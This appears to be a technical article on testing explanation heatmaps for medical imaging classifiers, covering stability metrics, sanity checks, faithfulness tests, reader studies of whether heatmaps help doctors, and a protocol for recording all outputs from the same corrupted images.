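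An average similarity score can hide large changes in a few patients' heatmaps. An average of 0.82 could come from 100 heatmaps each scoring 0.82, or from 90 scoring 0.90 and 10 scoring 0.10, with those 10 highlighting a different area of the image. When Attia and Mukherjee (2026) developed a skin lesion classifier in *CAMEO*, they scored the heatmap of each training image separately. They added slight noise, measured the structural similarity of the heatmaps, and used each image's score to decide how strongly to alter that image for further training.

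### Measuring the change

Structural similarity (SSIM) compares brightness, contrast and pattern. For two heatmaps with means m₁ and m₂, variances v₁ and v₂, and covariance c,

SSIM = (2m₁m₂ + a)(2c + b) / ((m₁² + m₂² + a)(v₁ + v₂ + b)),

where a and b are small constants that prevent division by zero. Software usually calculates SSIM in small windows and averages the results, so a shared blank background raises the score. Suppose a hot spot affects 5% of the windows and then jumps to a completely different 5%. The other 90% of the windows are blank in both heatmaps and score 1, so the average is still about 0.9.

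Spearman's rank correlation compares how two heatmaps order the same regions from hottest to coldest. It is 1 for the same order, about 0 for unrelated heatmaps and −1 for the reverse order. Multiplying all of a heatmap's values by a positive constant doesn't change the correlation. However, the order of thousands of unimportant background pixels can outweigh the order of the few that a doctor would notice.

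Intersection over union (IoU) measures the overlap of the hottest regions:

IoU = regions in both top sets / regions in either top set.

A tester might compare the top 20 cells of a 100-cell heatmap before and after adding noise. If 12 cells appear in both sets, the sets contain 20 + 20 − 12 = 28 different cells, and their intersection over union (IoU) is 12/28, or 0.43. Two random heatmaps would share about four of their top 20 cells, for an IoU of 4/36, or 0.11. This chance value rises with the share of cells kept, reaching about 0.33 for the top 50, so an IoU means little unless the tester also reports the size of the regions.

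Maximum sensitivity is the largest change found among many small changes to the image. A common version divides by the size of the original heatmap:

maximum sensitivity = largest value of ‖new heatmap − original heatmap‖ / ‖original heatmap‖,

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared cell values. Zero means no change. A tester can try only a limited number of changes, so the true maximum may be higher.

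The table shows these measures for an idealised version of the 100-cell example, in which the 20 hot cells have a value of 1 and the rest 0. SSIM is calculated over the whole heatmap at once. The last column gives the relative change for one altered image, and maximum sensitivity would be the largest such value.

| Hot cells shared | IoU | SSIM and rank correlation | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
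| 20 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 16 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| 12 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.89 |
| 4 (chance) | 0.11 | 0.00 | 1.26 |
| 0 | 0.00 | −0.25 | 1.41 |

The same movement gives quite different numbers on different measures, so a pass mark for one can't be used for another. None of these measures shows how far the hot spot moved. If the 20 cells form a block four rows high and five columns wide, moving it two columns to the side leaves 12 shared cells. The IoU would be the same if eight of the cells moved to the opposite lung instead. Reporting the distance between the heatmaps' centres of mass helps to tell these cases apart.

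A perfect stability score doesn't necessarily mean that a heatmap is useful. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026), a study of programs that recognise AI-generated images, found a maximum sensitivity under faint noise of 0.91 to 1.09 for three gradient methods, compared with zero for heatmaps that were useless because they were the same for every image. Smoothing can make a heatmap more stable, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that under certain conditions it does so without making the heatmap less accurate about the network's behaviour.

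### What tests on medical images have found

Kanamugire and Djoumessi tested networks that detect malaria parasites in images of blood cells. The rank correlation between Grad-CAM heatmaps of clean and corrupted images was above 0.90 for mild corruption and fell as the corruption got worse. Heatmaps changed less under blur than under random noise. They warn that explanations can become unreliable at noise levels found in real clinics, even when accuracy remains high. However, they selected images that the networks classified correctly before corruption, and don't mention removing images whose prediction changed afterward. At the highest noise level, the accuracy of one network fell to about 50%, so some of its heatmaps probably changed because the prediction did.

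Small samples make it hard to compare stability between hospitals or cameras. In *Reliability-Audited Explainable AI for Multi-Class Skin-Lesion Triage Under Cross-Device Domain Shift*, Shakir, Al-Imareen and colleagues (2026) altered skin images in six ways that should not affect the diagnosis, including 15% more brightness, slight blur and JPEG compression. They averaged the rank correlations for Grad-CAM++ and Integrated Gradients and rescaled the result to a range of 0 to 1. The mean score was 0.751 on images like the training data, 0.744 on smartphone images and 0.708 on a third collection.

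These scores make the explanations look more stable than they are, because the rescaling turns a correlation of zero into 0.5. A score of 0.75 corresponds to an average correlation of only 0.50. Each set contained 16 images, and the standard deviations ranged from 0.143 to 0.209, so chance could easily explain the differences between sets. Averaging the scores of the two attribution methods also hides whether one was much less stable than the other.

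Pooling results across diagnoses can hide changes in heatmaps. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) measured how strongly heatmaps concentrated on the chest, with 1 meaning no concentration. For a DenseNet-121, the pooled figure barely changed at one external hospital (−0.010, with a 95% interval from −0.042 to 0.028). But heatmaps for five of the six findings had become less concentrated, with falls of 0.230 for an enlarged heart and 0.193 for a collapsed lung. The pooled figure hid these falls because the mix of findings was different. The comparison involved different patients, so it can show a shift between hospitals but not how stable any one patient's heatmap is.

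### The framework by FDA scientists

Lago and colleagues, the FDA scientists whose four criteria appeared at the start, circulated their framework in June 2025 and published it in January 2026. They test the criteria in a fixed order: stability, plausibility, fidelity and then usefulness. The first three tests can use existing images, but testing usefulness requires doctors to do the task with and without the explanation, so rejecting poor heatmaps early saves the doctors' time.

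The framework includes a scorecard with a descriptive part and a quantitative part. The descriptive part lists the attribution method and its software version, the intended users, the task, the network, known failures and how the developers validated the method. The quantitative part gives the results for the criteria. The scorecard makes it harder to present a few attractive heatmaps as evidence, because readers can see which method produced them and how it performed.

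Lago and colleagues demonstrated the framework on 150 synthetic mammograms, half of which contained a lesion. Synthetic images let them vary the radiation dose for the same breast, which would be unethical with real patients. They applied two attribution methods, Eigen CAM and Ablation CAM, to a network that locates lesions. Eigen CAM extracts the dominant pattern across the feature maps, while Ablation CAM removes parts of the network one at a time and records the effect on the result. When the dose or the rotation changed, the similarity between heatmaps, measured by SSIM, IoU and mean squared difference, fluctuated notably, although the network's accuracy remained stable.

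The demonstration is less useful for judging how large the problem is in practice. One example rotates the breast by 50 degrees, far more than a small positioning error. The network also had an easier task than it would in a clinic, because the synthetic breasts vary less than real ones. Lago and colleagues present the case as an illustration and plan to apply the framework to clinical data. They set no pass marks and ask developers to justify their own for each task.

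Testing stability first is efficient, but it could lead evaluators to reject a heatmap that accurately shows what the network relies on. If noise makes the network rely on a different part of the image while giving the same diagnosis, the heatmap should change too. A low stability score therefore shows instability, but not whether it comes from the network or the attribution method.

### A ranking that depended on the method

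In their ICML position paper *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, Elangovan and Ting (2026) argue that nobody should call a network's explanations stable without naming the attribution method. They report an experiment with three networks that sort chest X-rays into normal, pneumonia, tuberculosis, COVID-19 and lung opacity.

The experiment measured how heatmaps changed during training, not how they responded to noise. Each of the three networks started with layers trained on ordinary photographs. Elangovan and Ting trained only the final layer for the first ten rounds, then fine-tuned the whole network for the next ten. All three networks had an AUROC above 99% after fine-tuning. Elangovan and Ting compared heatmaps from rounds 8 and 19 for the 2,430 of 3,354 test images that every network classified correctly in both rounds.

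They scaled the heatmaps to a range of 0 to 1, marked the areas above 0.2 and calculated the intersection over union (IoU) of those areas between rounds. They also calculated the Pearson correlation between the complete heatmaps.

| Network | IoU, LayerCAM | IoU, Grad-CAM++ | Correlation, LayerCAM | Correlation, Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 | 0.220 | 0.386 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 | 0.368 | 0.345 |
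| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 | 0.403 | 0.506 |

With LayerCAM, InceptionV3 had the most stable heatmaps by IoU, followed by DenseNet201. The two models swapped places with Grad-CAM++, and ResNet50V2 came last with both methods.

The reversal is less clear than it appears from these averages. Elangovan and Ting gave rare diagnoses more weight, so tuberculosis accounted for 53% of the result despite having at most 141 images. When every image counts equally, InceptionV3's lead with LayerCAM shrinks from 0.078 to 0.019, an effect they class as negligible, while DenseNet201's lead with Grad-CAM++ is 0.127. Pneumonia was the only diagnosis for which the leading network depended on the method. DenseNet201 led with both methods on normal and COVID-19 images, and InceptionV3 led with both on tuberculosis and lung opacity.

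The choice of similarity measure matters even more than the choice of attribution method. ResNet50V2 has the lowest IoU with both methods but also the highest correlation. InceptionV3 has the highest IoU in the table but the lowest correlation, which could happen if its marked areas were very large. Two unrelated areas that each covered 87% of the image would have an IoU of about 0.77. Elangovan and Ting don't report the size of the areas, so readers can't tell how much of the overlap is due to chance. Keeping the same share of each heatmap would have avoided this.

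InceptionV3 also started from a lower F1 score than DenseNet201 (0.767 compared with 0.935 at round 8), so it had more left to learn. Repeated training would help to show whether the differences between networks are due to chance. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026), a study of how authentic images look, found that Grad-CAM heatmaps stayed highly consistent when researchers trained the same type of network from ten random starting points. That makes chance a less likely explanation, but the study didn't use medical images or compare heatmaps before and after fine-tuning.

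Despite these weaknesses, the results support the narrower claim that the attribution method affects the stability score. For InceptionV3 on the same COVID-19 images, IoU was 0.720 with LayerCAM but 0.404 with Grad-CAM++. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect this. It derives a limit on how far an explanation can move, equal to the network's sensitivity to the image multiplied by the explanation's sensitivity to the network's output. The second factor depends on the attribution method.

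### Objections to testing several methods

Elangovan and Ting consider the objection that one well-chosen attribution method is enough. They reply that there is no accepted way to match methods to networks, and that InceptionV3 did well with LayerCAM but not with Grad-CAM++. This is a good answer to someone who claims that a network is stable in general, but it is less relevant to a hospital whose doctors only ever see LayerCAM heatmaps. Elangovan and Ting accept claims limited to a named method, and they want makers to specify the method in regulatory applications and repeat the validation if they change it. That would protect the hospital from a software update that replaces the heatmaps without changing the predictions.

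Elangovan and Ting also argue that unstable explanations matter even if the predictions stay accurate, because doctors need explanations they can trust, and heatmaps that highlight different anatomy for the same disease undermine this trust. This argument is convincing for noise, which changes neither the patient nor the network. It is much weaker for their own experiment, because fine-tuning is meant to change what a network has learned, and a heatmap that didn't reflect those changes would be a bad explanation. A low IoU between rounds 8 and 19 could therefore mean that the heatmaps correctly reflect a change in what the network has learned.

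The third objection they discuss is that attribution methods measure different things, so we should expect them to disagree. Elangovan and Ting largely accept this objection, and conclude that researchers should report at least two methods with different mathematical foundations. That follows if the claim is about the network. They also recommend choosing networks whose stability is similar across methods, which favours DenseNet201. But scores can be similar without being good, and on tuberculosis InceptionV3 had a higher IoU than DenseNet201 with both methods.

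Their recommendation also depends on how they weight the images. They propose a score equal to a network's mean stability minus the variance between methods, and report 0.736 for DenseNet201 and 0.675 for InceptionV3. They appear to have weighted every image equally in these figures. Applying the same formula to the weighted averages in their main results gives 0.694 for DenseNet201 and 0.706 for InceptionV3, which reverses the ranking. A team choosing between the two networks would do better to test the heatmaps its doctors will see, using the noise and positioning errors found in its own clinic.

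## Checking that a stable explanation is also a correct one

An attribution method that ignored the scan and coloured the middle of the right lung red on every chest X-ray would get a perfect stability score, because noise would never move the hot spot. But this constant map would contain no information about the patient or the classifier. It would still meet some definitions of a good explanation. Fayaz, Hagsong and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Artificial Intelligence*, describe a reliable explanation system as one that gives consistent results for similar inputs, which the constant map does. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) cites evidence that people trust robust explanations more, so a stable but uninformative map could mislead doctors more than an erratic one.

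Stability is still worth testing, because a very unstable map can't be right everywhere. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) considers the worst error an explanation makes about the network when the image changes slightly. If the explanation changes much more than the network's output does, this error is at least the difference between the two changes. A stable map can still be wrong, as the constant map shows. The table lists the tests that can expose a map that is stable but wrong.

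| Test | Result for the constant map | Exposes it? |
|---|---|---|
| Add faint noise to the image | Same heatmap | No |
| Use another patient's image | Same heatmap | Yes |
| Replace the trained network with a random one | Same heatmap | Yes |
| Delete the hottest regions | Prediction usually falls no faster than with random deletion | Usually |
| Compare with experts' markings | Depends on where the disease tends to be | Sometimes |

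The last two tests can give misleading results because some findings are nearly always in the same place. A heatmap that highlighted the heart in every patient would match most expert markings of an enlarged heart, and deleting that region would probably lower the prediction too. A tester can allow for this by averaging a method's heatmaps for one diagnosis over many patients, then scoring that average map on each patient. If the patients' own heatmaps score no better, they add no information about the individual patient.

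### Randomising the network

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two tests of an explanation method, since an explanation of a network should change when the network does. The first replaces the network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back towards the image, and compares the heatmaps at each stage. The second shuffles the training labels and trains a new network to memorise them. This network has learned nothing about how images relate to diagnoses, so its heatmaps should differ from those of the properly trained one.

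Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed. Guided backpropagation discards negative gradients on the way back to the image, and Guided Grad-CAM combines it with Grad-CAM. The heatmaps from these two methods barely changed even when the whole network was random, and they resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines shapes without a trained network. A tumour with a sharp border could therefore stand out in such a heatmap regardless of what the classifier had learned.

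Whether Integrated Gradients passed depended on how the researchers compared the maps. The rank correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers, but it stayed high if they ignored whether each pixel counted for or against the diagnosis. Grad-CAM passed, but that result also depends on the measure. On a network for ordinary photographs, the structural similarity (SSIM) between Grad-CAM's maps before and after randomisation was about as high as for the two methods that failed.

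A more serious problem is that pure noise gets nearly the best possible score, as Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) later proved in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. Two unrelated noise maps have a covariance of about zero, so their SSIM is also close to zero. In this test, a low SSIM counts as evidence that the explanation responded strongly to the change in the network, which gives noisy methods an unfair advantage.

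Binder and colleagues also argue that a correct heatmap should stay partly the same when a network's later layers are randomised. If the early layers filter out a patch of background, the later layers can't use it, whether trained or random, so the patch should score low in both maps. In one common type of network, where some signals bypass each layer, the outputs before and after randomising a layer were still correlated. In their experiments, guided backpropagation did badly on the randomisation test but clearly outperformed plain gradients and Integrated Gradients in tests that covered up parts of the image. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that guided backpropagation passed the checks on a redesigned task in which each image had several objects but only one determined the label.

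The randomisation test is still useful for rejecting a method whose maps don't change at all, such as the constant map, but it is a poor way to rank the remaining methods.

### Deleting and inserting parts of the image

The deletion test measures how faithfully a heatmap shows which parts of an image the network relies on. It removes regions from hottest to coldest and records the predicted probability of the diagnosis after each step. If the heatmap is faithful, the probability falls quickly, so a smaller area under the probability curve is better. The insertion test starts from a blank or blurred image and restores the hottest regions first, so a larger area is better. The table gives invented deletion results for one X-ray.

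| Share of image removed | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful map | 90% | 40% | 20% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 0.26 |
| Constant map | 90% | 85% | 75% | 50% | 20% | 10% | 0.56 |
| Random order | 90% | 80% | 70% | 55% | 25% | 10% | 0.56 |

The constant map does no better than random deletion. Papers need to include this random baseline because the area under the deletion curve also depends on how easily the classifier loses confidence. They should also state which pixels are deleted first. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) removes the least relevant pixels first, so a larger area is better in that paper.

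The main weakness of both tests is that the masked images look unlike any in the training data. A black patch on a chest X-ray, for example, could mimic the escaped air around a collapsed lung. The prediction may then change because of the patch, even if the network never relied on the tissue underneath. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* gives the same warning about solid patches on tissue slides.

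*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI, describes several alternatives. ROAD fills each gap with values estimated from the surrounding pixels, plus a little noise. For transformers, the tester can make the network skip the removed patches, although few medical imaging studies do this yet. The tester can also retrain the network on the masked images so that they are no longer unfamiliar to it. With retraining, several attribution methods did little better than a random ranking. But retraining produces a different network, which may learn to use evidence that the original did not use.

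*EvalAttAI* (2023) found that insertion and deletion can also contradict each other. Suppose an X-ray shows two lung nodules, either of which is enough for the diagnosis, and the heatmap marks only one. The heatmap scores well on insertion, because restoring the marked nodule brings the prediction back, but poorly on deletion, because the prediction changes little while the other nodule remains.

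A developer can also build heatmaps to get a high insertion score, as *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) did. A high score then shows that the restored pixels are enough to produce the prediction, but the network may reach it through different internal steps than it used on the full image. Testers should therefore report both curves, with at least two ways of filling the gaps, and be cautious about a method that scores best with only one of them.

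### Comparing heatmaps with experts' markings

*Assessing the Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (Arun and colleagues, 2021) tested eight attribution methods on chest X-rays of collapsed lungs and pneumonia. It measured how well the maps located the disease, whether they changed when the network's weights were randomised, and how similar they were between separately trained networks. Every method failed at least one test. On the collapsed lung images, five of the eight failed the randomisation test, and the method best at locating the disease had an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.224, compared with 0.404 for a network trained to outline it. Most methods were also less repeatable than the outlining networks.

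*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta et al., 2022) compared how well seven saliency methods and radiologists located ten findings. Grad-CAM was generally the best of the seven methods, but all of them did worse than the radiologists. Grad-CAM fell furthest behind the radiologists on small findings and those with complex shapes.

These results are strong evidence against using a heatmap to outline disease, but weaker evidence about fidelity, meaning whether the heatmap shows what the classifier relies on. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) points out that if a classifier relies on the area around a lesion, a heatmap that accurately shows this will get a low overlap score. A low score can therefore mean either that the heatmap is wrong or that the classifier relies on the wrong area.

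*Consistent explainable image quality assessment for medical imaging* reports newer, more encouraging results. It retrained its networks and found that the hottest point of the heatmaps from one method, NormGrad, fell in the right place in 86% of cases on one chest X-ray dataset. The average score hardly differed between the retrained networks. But the task was to find image quality problems, which may be easier to locate than disease, and similar averages don't show that each patient's heatmap stayed the same.

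Testing explanations is still uncommon. *Applications of interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* found that 62 of 75 studies had not evaluated the robustness of their explanations. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for 3D Medical Imaging*, an October 2026 review, reports that most studies still judge heatmaps mainly by eye. A method's results on photographs also may not carry over to scans. *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging* (2025) found that which explanation methods were suitable depended strongly on the type of data. Some of its tests used artificial diseases, which avoid the problem with experts' markings because the researchers decide where the evidence is.

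### Repeatability as a proxy for clinical relevance

*Establishing the robustness metric as a scalable proxy for clinical relevance* (*Medical Image Analysis*, June 2026) tested which measures of explanation quality can be trusted. It applied seven measures to eight attribution methods on brain MRI from two large collections, UK Biobank and the Alzheimer's collection ADNI, using two tasks and several network designs. It then checked whether each measure agreed with three kinds of clinical evidence: statistical maps of differences in brain tissue, known links with the volumes of brain regions, and radiologists' assessments.

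Many widely used measures had almost no correlation with the clinical evidence, and network design often influenced them more than the quality of the explanation did. Only one measure, called "Robustness", performed well throughout. It measures how stable explanations are when the same network is trained again from a different random start. This is different from adding noise to an image, so the result doesn't support using a noise test as a proxy.

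The constant map would get a perfect Robustness score, because retraining never changes it. The result may help someone choose between eight established methods, all of which depend on the network to some degree, but it can't show that an unfamiliar method is good. If developers design methods to score well on Robustness, the score may also stop tracking clinical relevance, since smoothing every map towards the same average would raise it.

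A simple safeguard is to combine retraining with randomisation. If heatmaps from two trained networks have a similarity of 0.80, and those from a trained and a random network have a similarity of 0.30, the difference of 0.50 reflects what training added. For the constant map, both similarities are 1, so the difference is zero. Pure noise also gives a difference of about zero, which addresses Binder and colleagues' objection.

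Agreement with clinical evidence also indicates whether an explanation is plausible more than whether it is faithful to the network. Two of the three comparisons concern regions where brains differ across many people, and a network need not use those regions for a particular patient. Measuring stability across training runs requires its own similarity measure, and the choice of measure can reverse a ranking, as it did for Elangovan and Ting.

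### How thresholds and annotations change the scores

The choice of settings may also explain why some of the conventional measures did badly. Suppose a lesion fills 5 of the 100 cells in a heatmap, and the method ranks exactly those five highest. The intersection over union (IoU) is 1 if the tester keeps the top five cells, but only 0.25 (5/20) with the top 20. If the five cells form a diagonal line and the expert marks the lesion by drawing a box around them, the box covers 25 cells, and keeping the top five gives an IoU of only 0.20 (5/25).

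*Unpacking the Evaluators* (Karagoz, Ozcelebi and Meratnia, 2026) tested such choices on two synthetic datasets, brain tumour MRI and chest CT. The study converted each outline into four kinds of annotation: the full region, its boundary, a box and a point. It scored heatmaps with four measures, using either the full range of heatmap values or only the hottest 10% of the image. The table shows some of the average scores. Zero is the mean of the four attribution methods under the same settings, and higher is better. "Saliency" is the plain gradient method.

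| Images and annotation | Heatmap values | Grad-CAM | Guided Grad-CAM | Integrated Gradients | Saliency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain MRI, region | All | 0.14 | 1.23 | −0.83 | −0.54 |
| Brain MRI, region | Hottest 10% | 1.21 | 0.29 | −0.86 | −0.64 |
| Chest CT, region | Hottest 10% | −0.37 | −0.26 | −0.40 | 1.03 |
| Chest CT, point | Hottest 10% | 0.49 | −0.02 | −0.68 | 0.22 |

On brain MRI, Guided Grad-CAM scored best when every heatmap value counted, but Grad-CAM scored best after thresholding. On chest CT, replacing the region with a point moved Grad-CAM from below average to first place. The heatmaps and lesions were the same each time. These relative scores can exaggerate small differences, and only 50 of the CT test scans had annotations. Even so, a paper that reports only one setting could have reached a different conclusion with another setting.

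Karagoz and colleagues also report a rank correlation of −0.17 on chest CT between the results with and without a threshold. This figure is less striking than it looks because it compares which kind of annotation suited each attribution method best and averages only four rankings of four items.

Their study doesn't test repeatability or radiologists' ratings, so it doesn't refute the case for Robustness. But it does make it harder to dismiss a conventional measure using only one threshold and one form of annotation. The pointing game, which only checks whether the hottest point falls inside the marked area, was the least sensitive to the threshold. Testers should set the threshold and form of annotation in the protocol and show how the ranking changes with other reasonable choices.

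### Stable answers without the image

Predictions can also be stable for the wrong reason. *Rethinking Closed-Ended Medical VLM Evaluation* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven vision-language models, which answer written questions about an image. The models answered yes/no questions from three medical benchmarks, first with the original image and then with no image, a black image or a random image from the same benchmark. The table averages the results over all models and benchmarks.

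| Input | Accuracy | Confidence | Same answer as with the right image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right image | 76.2% | 87.1% | – |
| No image | 54.4% | 79.0% | 60.4% |
| Black image | 54.0% | 79.4% | 57.3% |
| Random image | 56.0% | 90.1% | 61.9% |

The models were more confident with the wrong image than with the right one. But the 61.9% of answers that matched between the two conditions is only modestly above the roughly half expected by chance, given how often the models said yes in each. Accuracy also fell by about 20 points, which shows that the models did use the images for many questions.

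A confident answer to the wrong image can also be reasonable. If the question is about a collapsed lung and the replacement image is a brain scan, "no" makes sense, and the models did answer "no" more often with random images. The results without an image are clearer evidence of a problem, because nothing justifies 79% confidence when there is no image and accuracy is close to guessing.

Wu and colleagues also tried to predict which answers were wrong. Checking whether an answer stayed the same after they removed or degraded the image barely helped, with an AUROC of 0.54. Measuring the change in the model's preference between yes and no worked much better, at 0.71. Repeating the question and checking for agreement did poorly, because a model that relies on the question's wording can make the same mistake every time. Most of the models had 2 to 8 billion parameters, so the figures may not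 apply to the largest current ones. The study didn't examine heatmaps, but the swap is easy to try on any classifier.

### Whether explanations improve doctors' decisions

A heatmap that passes all these tests may still not help a doctor. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which people judged or used explanations of medical images. The median study had ten participants, and 41% of the studies didn't measure whether explanations changed diagnoses.

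Trust increased in 24 of the 33 studies that explicitly measured it, and decisions improved in 23 of the 34 that explicitly measured them. Only six studies explicitly tested safety, for example by including wrong predictions. Two of those reported a benefit and two reported harm.

The figure for decisions probably overstates what explanations contribute, because some studies compared doctors working alone with doctors who had both a prediction and an explanation. The table shows results, as described by Ud Din and colleagues, from studies by Jin, Natali, Rezaeian, Rezazade Mehrizi and their colleagues. These studies separate the effect of explanations from that of predictions or examine reliance on wrong advice.

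| Study | Readers | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jin | 35 neurosurgeons, 25 brain MRIs | No AI, then AI, then AI with heatmap | Accuracy 82.5%, 87.7%, 88.5% |
| Natali | 16 readers, orthopaedics | AI with or without heatmap | No gain in accuracy |
| Rezaeian | 28 clinicians, breast cancer | AI alone or with increasingly detailed explanations | Lower accuracy with more detail |
| Rezazade Mehrizi | 92 radiologists, 2,760 decisions | Heatmaps, with or without numerical attributes | Neither reduced reliance on wrong advice |

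In the study by Jin and colleagues, the prediction accounted for 5.2 of the 6 points gained. The heatmap added 0.8, which was not statistically significant, and 31% of the changes doctors made to their decisions because of the explanation were for the worse. The review still lists this study among those with a positive effect. The radiologists in the study by Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues saw hand-designed explanations, so better attribution methods alone may not solve the problem.

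Heatmaps can slightly raise doctors' average accuracy while making them miss many more of an AI system's mistakes. Suppose the system is right in 85 of 100 cases. Adding heatmaps to its predictions raises doctors' accuracy from 90% to 94% on those 85 cases, but lowers it from 50% to 30% on the 15 cases where the system is wrong. Doctors gain 3.4 correct diagnoses and lose 3, so their overall accuracy rises by 0.4 points. A reader study should therefore include an arm with the prediction alone and report results separately for right and wrong predictions.

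Some studies suggest this risk is real. In one experiment with six clinicians, explanations raised confidence in both correct and incorrect predictions. An early version of *FUTURE-AI* cites a study of ten ophthalmologists in which heatmaps led to "over-estimation of normal cases", which apparently means the ophthalmologists saw disease in healthy eyes.

Other kinds of explanation have done somewhat better. Showing 16 readers similar past cases raised accuracy from 78.8% to 80.9%. In the largest experiment, 118 people preferred altered images, which showed what would change the prediction, over two kinds of heatmap. But these participants were not medical experts, and their trust and satisfaction are not evidence that they would make better diagnoses.

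### Dropping heatmaps or keeping them for audits

Cabitza and Parimbelli (2026), in *Let XAI generate reliability metadata, not medical explanations*, want systems to show calibrated confidence, warnings about unfamiliar images and relevant reference cases instead of static explanations. The better-designed reader studies give this view considerable support because they found little benefit from heatmaps. An expert panel cited by *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* also rated accuracy and performance on new data as essential for AI tests in cancer care, but explainability as only recommended.

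The proposed replacements for heatmaps need testing too. Confidence scores can be badly wrong at a new hospital, as MedSigLIP-448's were in Asare's external test. In the study by Rezaeian and colleagues, the extra detail that failed to help clinicians included confidence scores, so the result doesn't favour them over heatmaps.

The argument for keeping heatmaps is stronger when developers and auditors use them than when doctors do. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* describes a role for explanations in analysing failures and checking whether a classifier relies on features that pathologists recognise. If many heatmaps highlight the edge of the slide, an auditor can crop the edge and see whether the predictions change. A misleading heatmap then wastes some of the auditor's time, but one shown to a doctor could affect a patient's diagnosis.

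An audit can also give false reassurance when several explanation methods agree, because they may all favour bright areas with sharp edges. In *Empirical Evaluation of Post Hoc Interpretability Methods for Clinical Trust*, Saranya and Suganya (2026) conclude that agreement between Grad-CAM and two other methods confirms that their networks relied mainly on brain tumours. To confirm this, they would need to remove the tumour or the background realistically and measure the effect on the predictions.

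On this evidence, heatmaps should by default be used to audit the classifier, not shown to doctors. Before showing them to doctors, a hospital should have evidence from a reader study that doctors perform better with the heatmap and the prediction than with the prediction alone, and that the heatmap doesn't make them more likely to follow wrong advice.

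## Running all the tests on the same images

Heatmaps are most useful to an auditor who can see each one's prediction and confidence. Separate tests lose that link. Suppose one test finds 120 wrong predictions among 1,000 noisy images, and another finds that noise moved 100 of the heatmaps. These totals don't show how many of the moved heatmaps belong to wrong predictions. If 80 do, a moved heatmap is a strong warning of an error. If only 12 do, the number expected by chance, a moved heatmap doesn't help identify errors.

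Zhang and colleagues saw signs of such a link when they sorted DenseNet-121's heatmaps by outcome. The heatmaps for confident false alarms looked like those for correct detections, but in missed cases the hot spot was closer to the edges of the X-ray. If that held in a larger sample, heatmaps would help find missed cases but not false alarms.

A prediction can also stay right while the confidence and the heatmap both change. Fillioux and colleagues point out that a network can keep giving the correct diagnosis while its confidence drifts far from its accuracy. *Recalibration of deep learning models for abnormality detection in smartphone-captured chest radiograph* (2021) shows a case where the heatmap moved. On the original X-ray, the heatmap's hot spot was on an abnormal area in the lower right lung. On a smartphone photograph of the same X-ray, the label was still "consolidation" (lung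 tissue filled with fluid or other material), but the hot spot was on the collarbone. An accuracy test would count both predictions as correct. This is a single chosen example, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

### One record for every image and severity

The remedy is to save all the outputs together and calculate every measure from the same record.

1. Freeze the classifier, its recalibration, the decision threshold and the attribution method.
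2. Create the corrupted versions of each test image once, so that every classifier receives the same pixels.
3. For each version, including the clean one, save the patient, image, corruption, severity, seed, label, logits and full list of probabilities.
4. Save the heatmap for the diagnosis predicted on the clean image. If noise changes the prediction, save a heatmap for the new diagnosis as well.
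5. At each severity, calculate accuracy, AUROC, calibration and heatmap similarity from the same cases.
6. For each image, record whether the prediction is right, how much its confidence changed and how much its heatmap moved. Count how often these changes occur together.
7. For confidence intervals, draw patients once per bootstrap round and recalculate every measure for those patients.

The tester needs the full list of probabilities, not just the confidence, to check class-wise calibration or apply a different threshold later. The tester should also save heatmaps before any scaling, to be able to compare ways of normalising them. Storage is rarely a problem for coarse heatmaps. With 2,000 images, three corruptions and five severities, the record has 32,000 rows. Grad-CAM heatmaps of 7 × 7 cells would take up about 6 MB in total, while pixel-level heatmaps 224 pixels wide would need about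 6.4 GB.

The record should include images whose prediction changes. Elangovan and Ting left out misclassified images, which is reasonable for studying heatmaps alone, but the tester then cannot check whether heatmaps change more when predictions are wrong. With a complete record, the tester can calculate results both with and without these images.

Testers should also calculate correlations between the measures separately at each noise level. More noise tends to worsen all the measures, so pooling the levels could make changes in confidence and heatmaps look linked even if they occurred on different images.

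### Three classifiers under the same noise

Suppose three classifiers each get 900 of 1,000 clean images right and are perfectly calibrated. Each gives 800 images a confidence of 95% and gets 760 of them right. It gives the other 200 a confidence of 70% and gets 140 right. The tester then adds the same moderate noise to the images for all three classifiers.

| | Accuracy | Average confidence | ECE | Brier score | Heatmap overlap with clean image |
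|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three, clean | 90.0% | 90.0% | 0 | 0.080 | 1.00 |
| A, noisy | 90.0% | 97.2% | 0.072 | 0.089 | 0.80 |
| B, noisy | 77.5% | 77.5% | 0 | 0.161 | 0.75 |
| C, noisy | 90.0% | 90.0% | 0 | 0.080 | 0.25 |

The Brier score here compares confidence with whether the prediction is right. Overlap is the IoU of the hottest 20% of each heatmap, and would be about 0.11 by chance.

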